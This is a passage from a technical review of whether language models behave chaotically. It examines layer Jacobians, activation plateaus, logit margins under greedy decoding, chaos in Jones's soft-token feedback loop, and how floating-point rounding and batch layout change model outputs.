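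Eigenvalues, the usual test of stability, are a poor guide to this growth. For example, a matrix that turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector toward zero. But the vector (0, 1) first becomes (10, 0.5), about ten times as long, and takes ten steps to shrink to a length of about 0.2. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular to one another, called non-normal matrices, can produce such temporary growth. In a network with a few dozen layers, all the growth may be of this temporary kind.

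Fernando and Guitchounts tested the role of non-normality by removing it from each layer's average Jacobian while leaving the eigenvalues unchanged. In Llama, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4 and the size of the combined Jacobian fell by several orders of magnitude, so much of the growth in this linear model of the network came from non-normality. They also report that about 98 per cent of eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations, and take this as a sign of how transformers route information. But complex pairs are common in large matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random entries would have about 51 real eigenvalues, leaving almost 99 per cent in complex pairs.

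In Llama's early layers, the directions that a layer stretched most overlapped little with the directions it turned them into. The overlap rose from 0.04 in layer 2 to about 0.70 in layer 29, mainly because the residual path, which passes a difference on unchanged, accounted for a growing share of each layer's effect. The largest singular values were fairly stable across the middle and late layers, while the smallest became tiny in the late ones. This is compatible with the late decrease that Jaca and colleagues measured, since a layer can shrink a typical disturbance by nearly erasing some of the disturbance's directions.

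These Jacobians omit one source of sensitivity. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each text's last token through an isolated layer with no other tokens present. A lone token can attend only to itself, so a disturbance cannot shift attention between tokens. In a full context, such shifts could add growth that the measured spectra don't include.

### Apparent recovery from a disturbance

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, in which the network recovers from a disturbance. It compares later layers of the residual stream in runs with and without an added vector. The cosine similarity between the two streams returned toward 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially. The paper attributes this to the network "actively" attenuating disturbances.

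Both observations are possible even if the disturbance doesn't shrink. If the stream has length 10 and a perpendicular disturbance has length 5, the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed streams is 0.89. If the stream grows to length 40 while the disturbance stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.99. The part of the difference along the injected vector can also disappear because later layers turn the difference into other directions, as the early layers of Llama do. The length of the whole difference divided by the length of the stream would measure recovery better than either quantity.

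### Quasi-Lyapunov exponents and reasoning

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, go further than the other studies and claim that a model's reasoning ability comes from a chaotic process. In what they call cognitive activation, the output of each stage determines how the next stage extracts information from the weights. They apply this idea to successive layers, tokens and steps of written reasoning. They use a quasi-Lyapunov exponent, which adapts the Lyapunov exponent to layers, to divide a network into regions of convergence and divergence.

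Cognitive activation does not require chaos or a complicated network. In the product wx, the input x determines how the output depends on the weight w, so a single multiplication has the property the theory describes. A chain of such multiplications has it at every stage without being chaotic.

Li and colleagues found that the hidden states grew exponentially with depth in a 40-layer model that they identify as Qwen2-14B. The states grew by a factor of about 1.3 per layer up to layer 9 and 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, or roughly 90-fold in total. The hidden states of a minority of tokens, all from the text that the system adds before the user's prompt, grew in sudden steps instead.

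The 8 per cent increase per layer is in the size of the state, whereas a Lyapunov exponent measures growth in the difference between two states. These can be unrelated. For example, the map x → x + 1 keeps increasing x but leaves the difference between any two states unchanged. Even if differences also grew by 8 per cent per layer, the model would only resemble the map x → 1.1x, which is not chaotic.

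Li and colleagues also report that small changes to the initial values have a large effect on the model's reasoning, which they take as confirmation that language models are chaotic. However, a steep function can respond in the same way without being chaotic. Damage to reasoning also does not show that chaos produces reasoning, since a disturbance can spoil any calculation that depends on the disturbed numbers. A quasi-Lyapunov exponent over 40 layers with different weights is a finite-time quantity. It can be used to find the layers in which differences grow, but it is not evidence of chaos in the sense of long-run behaviour.

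### Stable regions

Other studies found large regions of the space of hidden states where changes barely affect the output. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel gradually moved GPT-2's residual stream from one state to another and saw the output stay nearly constant, change abruptly, and then stay nearly constant again. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

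They took two prompts and recorded the hidden state of the last token after the first layer, which gave two vectors, A and B. Then they ran the first prompt again, replacing that hidden state with

A + α(B − A),

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the output of the last layer had moved from its original position, and divided this by the distance it had moved at α = 1.

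One pair of prompts began with the same words about a house at the end of a street, but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The most likely next words were "quiet" and "a", respectively. The output hardly changed while the state was near A or B, and most of the change happened in a narrow range between them. The difference between the two words' logits followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions; other researchers call them activation plateaus.

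Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the change was almost linear. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Replacing the state after the seventh layer instead of the first made the jump smoother, though still clear.

Geometry could cause part of the jump, but it can't be the main cause, because the same geometry applies to untrained models, which showed no such jump. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the point moving along the straight line between them changes direction twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end, and normalization makes the later blocks respond mainly to direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by rotating the hidden state toward a chosen direction while keeping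 its length constant. It reports that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement, and that the response is stronger in some directions than in others.

The evidence from similar prompts is weaker. For pairs such as sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly with α. Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in the same stable region. But they scaled each curve to end at 1, so a straight line shows that the output changed at a steady rate, not that it changed little.

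### How flat regions and steep growth fit together

Repeatedly applying the map x → 3x² − 2x³ to numbers between 0 and 1 shows how stable regions could arise from layers. The points 0, 1/2 and 1 stay where they are. The slope is zero at 0 and 1, so differences near those points shrink rapidly. For example, a state of 0.1 becomes 0.028, then 0.0023, then 0.000016. At 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so differences near it grow. The states 0.45 and 0.55 start 0.1 apart, but after five steps they are at about 0.17 and 0.83.

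With each repetition, the regions around 0 and 1 become flatter and the boundary between them becomes steeper, just as plateaus become more pronounced with more layers. Near the boundary, the finite-time exponent is about ln 1.5, or 0.41 per step, which is higher than in many chaotic systems. The map is still not chaotic, because every starting point except 1/2 settles at 0 or 1. Differences grow only near the boundary, and only until the two states have moved into different regions, whereas in a chaotic map they grow around almost every state.

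Farid describes a similar pattern that Storm and colleagues reported in trained image classifiers in 2023. The finite-time exponents were largest along narrow ridges in input space, and these ridges separated the classes. The output of a classifier that gives different answers on either side of a boundary has to change steeply somewhere.

Farid measured the positive exponents in Pythia at hidden states that real prompts produced, where Janiak and colleagues would expect a plateau, so boundaries alone do not explain them. Some of the discrepancy arises because the spectral norm describes the most sensitive of thousands of directions, and the line from one prompt's state to another's will usually have only a small component along that direction. The whole stack has an effective rank of about seven, so the network can be highly sensitive in a few directions and much less sensitive in the rest.

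The curves also hide growth because they show the output's movement as a share of its total change. Suppose two hidden states are 10 units apart after the first layer and their outputs are 200 units apart. Moving a tenth of the way from one state to the other changes the state by 1 unit. If the output then moves by 2 per cent of its total change, the curve looks flat and the region appears stable, but the output has moved by 4 units, so the difference has grown fourfold. If 60 per cent of the change happens in the middle tenth of the path, the difference grows 120-fold there.

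The linear response that Jaca and colleagues measured fits this account. Small disturbances would rarely cross a boundary, and within one region a smooth function responds to them in proportion. A larger disturbance that crossed a boundary would have a far greater effect than proportionality predicts. One could test the account by computing the spectral norm of the whole stack at each point on the path between two prompts, along with the growth of small changes along that path. If stable regions work like the simple map, both should peak at the jump. If the norm is equally high everywhere and only the growth along the path varies, the stack is just as sensitive on the plateaus, but to changes in other directions.

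## When does a small internal difference change the generated text?

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so a small difference inside the model changes the text only when it changes which token that is. The new token then becomes part of the input at every later step.

### The logit margin

The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. If the leading token has a logit of 9 and the runner-up has 7, the margin is 2. A disturbance that adds 0.5 to both logits leaves the margin at 2. One that lowers the first logit by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.3 cuts the margin to 1.6. The model chooses the same token in both cases. If the initial margin had been 0.3, the second disturbance would have changed the token.

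How often this happens depends on how common small margins are. If one token in ten has a margin below 1, and the margins in that range are evenly spread, then one token in 10,000 has a margin below 0.001. A disturbance that shifts margins by 0.001 could change the text only at those tokens. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one such near-tie is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

in a text of n tokens. That is about 10 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 63 per cent for 10,000. The calculation assumes that near-ties occur independently. If they cluster, for example at the start of sentences, more texts will contain none at all.

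The disturbance stays the same size throughout the text, so a long text is more likely to change than a short one only because it has more points where the two most likely next tokens could be nearly tied.

When a small internal difference changes a token, the new token introduces a much larger difference. Jones calculated that the two most distant token embeddings in Qwen2.5-0.5B are 1.21 apart, about 3,000 times the length of the disturbances that Jaca and colleagues used in a larger model based on the same family. The meaning may still stay the same, since a text that continues with "large" can reach the same answer as one that continues with "big".

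### Disturbing the prompt of a reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues tested this in their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by comparing runs whose prompt embeddings differed by small random vectors. They used greedy decoding and prompts that asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel.

In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs chose the same tokens at first. While they did, the distance between their hidden states could even shrink, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. When one token differed, the distance jumped and soon levelled off, so exponential curves fitted poorly. The other 10 per cent followed various other patterns. The distance between the meanings of whole sentences rose more smoothly, but this measure averages over many words, which blurs sudden changes.

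Jaca and colleagues suggest that the disturbance accumulates, amplified by attention, until it is large enough to change which token is chosen. They compare this with chaotic systems in which neighbouring trajectories stay together in calm regions and separate quickly elsewhere. But a disturbance of constant size would produce the same quiet period and jump if it eventually reached a point where the top two tokens were nearly tied, so we can't tell from the curve's shape which explanation is right.

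The design of a transformer also limits how much a disturbance can grow during the quiet period. As long as both runs choose the same tokens, each new token enters the first layer as the same fixed embedding. Any difference has to come from the stored hidden states of earlier tokens, and every path from the disturbed prompt to the current logits passes through each layer only once. Because attention weights sum to one and normalization limits the size of the inputs, each layer can multiply the largest disturbance at any token by at most some constant c. The model's 28 layers can therefore multiply it by at most c²⁸, regardless of how many tokens the model has generated.

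This ceiling could be very high, so it doesn't guarantee stable text. But it does mean that a disturbance can't keep growing exponentially from token to token while the two texts are the same. To do so, the difference would have to return to the first layer at each step, and in ordinary decoding only a changed token can carry it there. The poor exponential fits are what one would expect from such a system.

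### How much of the disturbance is rounding?

Jaca and colleagues added vectors with lengths between 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, at or below the rounding level of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ that they found inside the network. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the early layers enlarge a disturbance before it reaches that point. Even so, the comparison suggests that the added disturbance is close in size to the rounding error.

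The disturbance can also be lost to rounding as it enters the network. Jaca and colleagues define its length over the embeddings of the whole prompt. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a length of 4 × 10⁻⁴ spread over 76,800 numbers changes each of them by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart. If the embedding entries are near 0.01 and the program stores them in 16 bits, rounding would erase most of the changes and turn the rest into full steps of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶.

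Even then, the disturbance causes the texts to diverge, since greedy decoding would produce identical texts from identical inputs if the computer did the arithmetic in the same order. But the first-divergence time may depend on the size of the rounding errors and hardly at all on the size of the disturbance. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers would show which matters.

### Limiting how far attention can reach

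Jaca and colleagues also restricted attention to a sliding window of the latest w tokens and measured when the runs first diverged. With w = 1, each token could attend only to itself and the runs never diverged. With very small windows of more than one token, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows they never diverged, and with large windows they diverged, but later than with the very small ones.

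They attribute the stable intermediate range to the disturbed prompt sliding out of the window. The prompt's influence lasts longer than that, because information can move up to w − 1 tokens forward at each layer. With w = 16 and 28 layers, the prompt can affect the logits for another 28 × 15 = 420 tokens. If the two runs generate the same tokens for that long, the disturbance is gone, apart from rounding. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 28,000 tokens, far longer than any of their runs.

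They conclude from this experiment that attention carries the growth of the disturbance. Attention certainly carries the disturbance between tokens, because no other part of a transformer moves information between them, but first-divergence times don't show whether the disturbance grows on the way. The almost immediate divergence at very small windows might have a simpler cause. A model that can attend to only a few tokens is operating outside its training conditions, so its predictions may be less certain and its margins smaller. Measuring the margins at each window size would test this. The disturbance in this experiment was also only 10⁻⁴, further below the rounding level than in the other experiments.

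### Patterns in the hidden states

After the first layer, where hidden states are still close to the token embeddings, the recurrence plots contained mostly isolated dots, like noise. After the last layer, they showed many short diagonals, along with blocks where the text stayed on one subject and grids where the model was producing a list. The correlation dimension of first-layer states resembled that of random vectors, while last-layer states appeared to occupy far fewer dimensions. Jaca and colleagues don't treat the value as precise because it depends on the choice of distance. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this last-layer pattern.

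Jaca and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of chaos in the deeper layers, but repetition in the text can produce short diagonals without chaos. Farid observed such repetition in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on 18 school mathematics problems. At a temperature of 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, though never exactly the same ones, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. The patterns Jaca and colleagues found are therefore compatible with chaos but add little evidence for it.

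### Must greedy text eventually repeat?

The main objection to chaos in greedy decoding is that a run with a fixed-size window must end in a cycle, because the window can hold only finitely many token sequences. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the window. Suppose each window led to a randomly chosen successor. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of one token, a run would typically repeat after about 490 steps. With a window of ten tokens, it would take about 10²⁶ steps, more than any computer could run.

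Real models can repeat themselves much sooner. Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M with greedy decoding on 40 prompts each, for 320 tokens. In both models, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. The loops became harder to leave as they repeated. In GPT-2, the smallest logit margin in a loop had a median of 0.36 on the second repetition, 2.33 on the sixth and 3.63 on the twentieth. A disturbance that shifts margins by 1 could therefore end many loops at the second repetition but far fewer at the sixth. Both models are small and older, but the problem isn't confined to them. Farid notes that DeepSeek recommends temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models, partly to prevent endless repetition. Jaca and colleagues used greedy decoding on one of these models, so it would be useful to know how many of their runs ended in loops.

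If the context keeps growing, it never returns to an earlier state, so the finite-state argument no longer applies. But this doesn't make the process chaotic. Chaos requires states to stay within bounds, and that requirement is hard to apply to a state that gains new components at every step.

Transformers keep continuous hidden states when they store the keys and values of earlier tokens, so these states can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. In ordinary decoding, however, the differences can't return to the first layer. They can keep growing exponentially only if the model feeds back a continuous output.

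This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in Farid's paper. He writes that the generation-time exponent has not been measured, but his table of concepts lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Jaca and colleagues showed that generated texts separate in jumps, and Jones obtained reliable exponents only for the soft-token map, so neither study provides an exponent for ordinary text generation.

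### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Jones studied the soft-token map in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, most closely in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. This model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x of 896 numbers and computes a probability pₜ for every token t. If eₜ is the embedding of token t, the next x, called the soft token, is

F(x) = Σ pₜeₜ, with p = softmax(z(x)/T),

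where z(x) are the logits and T is the temperature. The new x replaces the old one, so the context never grows and x is the complete state. A small difference in x passes through all the layers again at every step, so the ceiling that applies to ordinary decoding disappears.

The last stage of this loop, the readout, can enlarge a difference. Suppose, for example, that there are two tokens with embeddings a and b and probabilities p and 1 − p, and let g be the first token's logit minus the second's.

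1. The soft token is pa + (1 − p)b, so when p changes by a small amount δp, the soft token moves by (a − b)δp.
2. The softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). A small change δg therefore changes p by p(1 − p)δg/T.
3. In this model the same matrix serves as input embeddings and output weights, so g = (a − b)·h, where h is the final normalized hidden state. A change δh changes g by (a − b)·δh.
4. Together, these steps move the soft token by

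(1/T) · p(1 − p)(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ δh.

The matrix p(1 − p)(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ is the covariance of the embedding when the token is a with probability p and b otherwise. With a full vocabulary, the readout gain is likewise Σ/T, where Σ is the covariance of all embeddings under the model's predictions. The derivative of the whole loop is ΣJ/T, where J is the network's Jacobian, which gives the change in h for a small change in x.

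If the two embeddings are one unit apart, the readout gain along the line between them is p(1 − p)/T:

| Temperature | Gain at an exact tie | Gain with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the temperature increases the gain at a tie and almost eliminates it elsewhere. As the temperature approaches zero, the smooth response becomes the abrupt threshold of greedy decoding.

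Jones used this formula to show that the loop cannot be chaotic at very high temperatures, where the division by T shrinks every difference, or at very low temperatures if the margin stays well away from zero. Chaos should therefore occur in between, and he found it at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9 without any other intervention. People often sample text in this range. The proven limit for high temperatures is far less precise, at 2,700 or more, because it is based on the worst case at every step.

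The readout alone cannot produce cycles or chaos in models that, like this one, use the same matrix for input and output. Jones proved that if x went straight to the readout, with no transformer in between, a kind of energy would fall at every step until the state stopped moving.

### Chaotic and repeating loops

Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream at a middle layer. One scan covered 512 × 512 combinations in a narrow range. About 30 per cent were chaotic by his criteria, and most of the rest settled into a repeating cycle. In another scan, more than half were chaotic. In the 100,000-step checks described earlier, 74 per cent of the chaotic combinations sampled from the first scan and 92 per cent of those from the second did not settle into a cycle. He chose these regions because they contained interesting behaviour,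 so the percentages do not measure how common chaos is overall. Over a much wider range of temperatures and steering strengths, between 5.9 and 14.9 per cent of combinations were chaotic, depending on the prompt.

In one periodic region, the most probable tokens cycled through a blank line, "The" and "existence". With slightly stronger steering, the model switched irregularly between paragraphs that began "The question" and "The existence". The transition between order and chaos also followed a known law. As Jones changed the steering, the cycle's length doubled from 3 to 6, then to 12, and so on, and each doubling needed a smaller change than the one before. In many simple maps, including the family that contains 4x(1 − x), the ratio of successive changes approaches 4.6692. Jones's last measured ratio was 4.6688. Together with the long runs, this is much stronger evidence of chaos than sensitivity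 alone.

The steering vector did not need a particular meaning to cause chaos. One that represented philosophical sentences made 6.8 per cent of combinations chaotic in one scan, and three random vectors of the same length made 7.6 to 12.5 per cent chaotic. Most of the growth that steering added came from the readout, which enlarged relative differences about 13 times as much per step in the chaotic runs as in nearly unsteered runs at the same temperature. Growth in the network itself barely changed. More tokens were competing in the chaotic runs, but Jones doesn't claim to have shown that this competition caused the chaos.

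Larger models were not always more stable. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7-billion-parameter version on all eight test prompts. With steering, about 21 per cent of one scan of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was chaotic, but Jones confirmed chaos at only six of 1,024 combinations in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Even when the hidden state is chaotic, the text changes only when a difference exceeds the margin between the two most probable tokens. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic runs, and in 65 of them the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 measured steps. In the clearest case, a small difference grew by about 9.5 per cent per step, but the same seven tokens kept recurring as the most probable, while the probability of one of them varied irregularly between 0.235 and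 0.254. In other chaotic runs, two copies that started 10⁻¹⁰ apart produced the same tokens for 10 to 151 steps, then differed at a step where no token had a clear lead.

### Changing only the batch layout

A graphics processor handles several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Jones used this effect as a natural disturbance, running each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the 0.5-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point. He used 64-bit numbers and changed only how the loops were grouped into batches.

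| Over 1,500 steps | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| States moved more than 1% apart | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Most probable tokens differed in the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

The chaotic runs separated at about the time predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. For example, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ that grows at a rate of 0.3 per step reaches 1 per cent after about 107 steps. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed, the two runs were identical to the last bit, which confirms that the batch layout caused the difference. He found almost the same contrast in three larger models, where all 68 chaotic loops separated but only one of 68 periodic loops did.

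The contrast disappeared in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, where almost all the runs, including periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. A single rounding error in this format can be as large as 0.4 per cent, so it needs little growth to reach 1 per cent. At this precision, a difference between two runs is weak evidence of whether the loop is chaotic.

### From soft tokens to answers

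The soft-token map starts from the same prompt at every step and carries over only one vector. Jones tested whether instability also matters when a model answers questions, using Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model while the context grows.

Jones gave two models 96 additions of two-digit numbers, running each addition once alone and once in a batch with three others. At settings where the models often failed, the batch layout changed 56 per cent of the answers in the smaller model and 55 per cent in the larger one. At a higher temperature, where the models solved at least 90 of the 96 additions, the batch layout changed no answers. In a separate test on new additions, Jones prevented each step's rounding difference from carrying over into the next. The share of changed answers fell from 47 to 0.8 per cent in the smaller model and from 41 per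 cent to zero in the larger one, so the changes depended on feedback from one step to the next.

Poor performance may explain more of Soft Thinking's instability than its continuous feedback does. On 256 school mathematics problems, changing the batch size altered 21 per cent of Soft Thinking's answers in Qwen2.5-7B. When Jones fed back only the most probable token, 17.6 per cent still changed, which is not clearly different. With ordinary greedy reasoning, only 2.3 per cent changed, but the model also solved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with no more than 30 per cent with Soft Thinking.

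In three reasoning models, changing the batch layout altered between 14.5 and 28.9 per cent of Soft Thinking answers and between 10.2 and 21.5 per cent of those from ordinary sampling. Nearly all the changes occurred on problems where at least one run reached its token limit. On problems that both runs finished, the layout changed 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of the 477 from ordinary sampling.

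Chaos in the soft-token map also does not predict how well a model answers in ordinary use. Jones gave 4,000 two-digit multiplication problems to Qwen2.5-7B and sampled its answers in the usual way. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its soft-token map chaotic, but the gap disappeared when he accounted for problem difficulty. In another test, slight steering switched the map between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher in the chaotic condition, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

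## Can rounding errors alone change a model's answer?

Rounding errors can change what a model writes even when the prompt, weights and decoding method stay the same. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In a language model, this order depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU) and on how many other requests the server is handling.

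### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits, so the way numbers are grouped can change their total. This means that, unlike ordinary addition, it is not associative. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

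The same thing happens in the number formats that language models use. Just above 1, neighboring numbers are about 0.0078 apart in bfloat16 (BF16), 0.001 apart in FP16, another 16-bit format, and 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but some other sums still depend on the order.

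### What changes the order

A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, but a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose order depends on which calculation finishes first. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) therefore rejects the common explanation that answers to the same prompt vary because the GPU adds results in whatever order they finish. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU also gave identical results down to the last bit.

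The batch size varies, and Jones changed it on purpose in his soft-token loops. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of thousands of smaller products. A large batch produces enough entries to keep every GPU core busy, so one core can add up each sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. In one test, Horace He multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, which could each be as large as a million.

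In attention, the order of additions can also depend on how the server divides up a text. Suppose the software processes tokens in blocks of 32. A text of 128 tokens makes four blocks. But if the server has already stored the first 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first part and two for the second, so it combines five partial sums instead of four.

A server can therefore be deterministic and still give a user different answers to the same prompt. It would return the same results for the same set of simultaneous requests, but users don't control what other people send.

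Different GPU types add another source of variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, searched for the fastest way to do nine matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Only three of the nine multiplications had the same fastest method on all three GPUs. The GPUs' specialised units for matrix multiplication also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

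### How much the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

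That first difference doesn't affect the accuracy of the answer. To find out how often rounding does affect accuracy, Yuan and colleagues gave mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviations across these configurations for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. For length, the standard deviation was calculated for each problem and then averaged.

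| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy in FP16 | Accuracy in FP32 | Length in BF16 (tokens) | Length in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's summary reports up to 9 per cent variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in response length for the first model. These are standard deviations, so the full range was wider. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 results means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart.

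For comparison, if the model had an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. So a single greedy run in BF16 measured this model's ability about as unreliably as a single run with random sampling. Larger test sets average out much of the variation. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

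The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to reach a near-tie. They also had a higher output limit, 32,768 tokens compared with 2,048 for the other two, so the difference in length variation isn't due only to how the models reason.

In one example, two runs diverged where the model was choosing between "know" and "have". The first run gave them probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 per cent, a logit margin of 0.125. In the second, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, a margin of almost zero. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have caused the whole change.

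### Do the errors grow as the text gets longer?

Jaca and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether a disturbance grows from token to token or stays small and matters only when the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. For rounding errors, Cooper and colleagues' results support the second explanation.

Logit margins measured at 2.6 million positions in text from three models were typically large, with medians between 4 and 19. But about 1 per cent of positions had a margin below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. For small margins, the share of positions below a given value was roughly proportional to that value.

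They then compared the same model on different GPUs. In BF16, changing the GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063. With LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, the typical shift was between 0.000018 and 0.000036. About half of all shifts narrow the margin, and only those can change the token. If 10 per cent of margins per unit lie near zero, the chance of a changed token is about

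½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.003 in BF16, and ½ × 0.1 × 0.00002 = 0.000001 with LayerCast.

Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one change is then about 61 per cent in BF16 and 0.03 per cent with LayerCast. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using the measured distributions of margins and shifts. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the measured share of problems on which the texts differed ranged from 0.08 to 100 per cent, and the predicted share was typically 1.5 times the measured one. The calculation uses one distribution of shifts for all positions, so it doesn't require errors to grow as the text gets longer.

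The same data also provide a more direct test of exponential growth, because the shifts with LayerCast are about 1,700 to 3,500 times smaller than in BF16. If errors grew exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, the LayerCast errors would reach the starting size of the BF16 errors after about 80 tokens, and most long answers would still differ. But with LayerCast, the share of GSM8K problems with differing texts fell from 70.8 to 0.23 per cent in Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2024, it fell from 100 per cent to zero in two of the models and from 87 per cent to zero in the third. These results rule out growth near that rate, but not growth hundreds of times slower.

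Greater precision makes changed tokens rarer, but only identical arithmetic eliminates them. The share of margins below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold, so making the errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer.

Two apparently identical runs can differ for reasons other than rounding. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changes at midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that the date change alone could make it look as if the hardware had changed the answer on up to 37.6 per cent of problems.

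### Is rounding evidence of chaos?

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, claim that rounding makes language models behave chaotically. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 from each, mainly in FP32. They added a vector of length ε to the input embeddings, measured how far the final hidden state moved, and divided this distance by ε to get an apparent slope. They describe three ranges:

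- When ε is small enough, the output doesn't change by even one bit.
- When ε is somewhat larger, rounding errors dominate. The output jumps irregularly, and the direction of the added vector hardly matters.
- When ε is much larger, for example 0.1, the real effect of the change dominates, and the output moves most in the directions to which the model is most sensitive.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama's output first changed when ε was about 10⁻¹⁰. This threshold was similar for all 4,096 singular directions, although the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero.

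FP32 rounding can explain a threshold of this size. A vector of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 numbers changes each by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². FP32 numbers near 0.01 are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so an entry of that size rounds back to its old value. Near 0.00001 they are about 9 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so an entry of that size does change. The threshold may therefore be the point at which a few very small entries in the embedding start to change.

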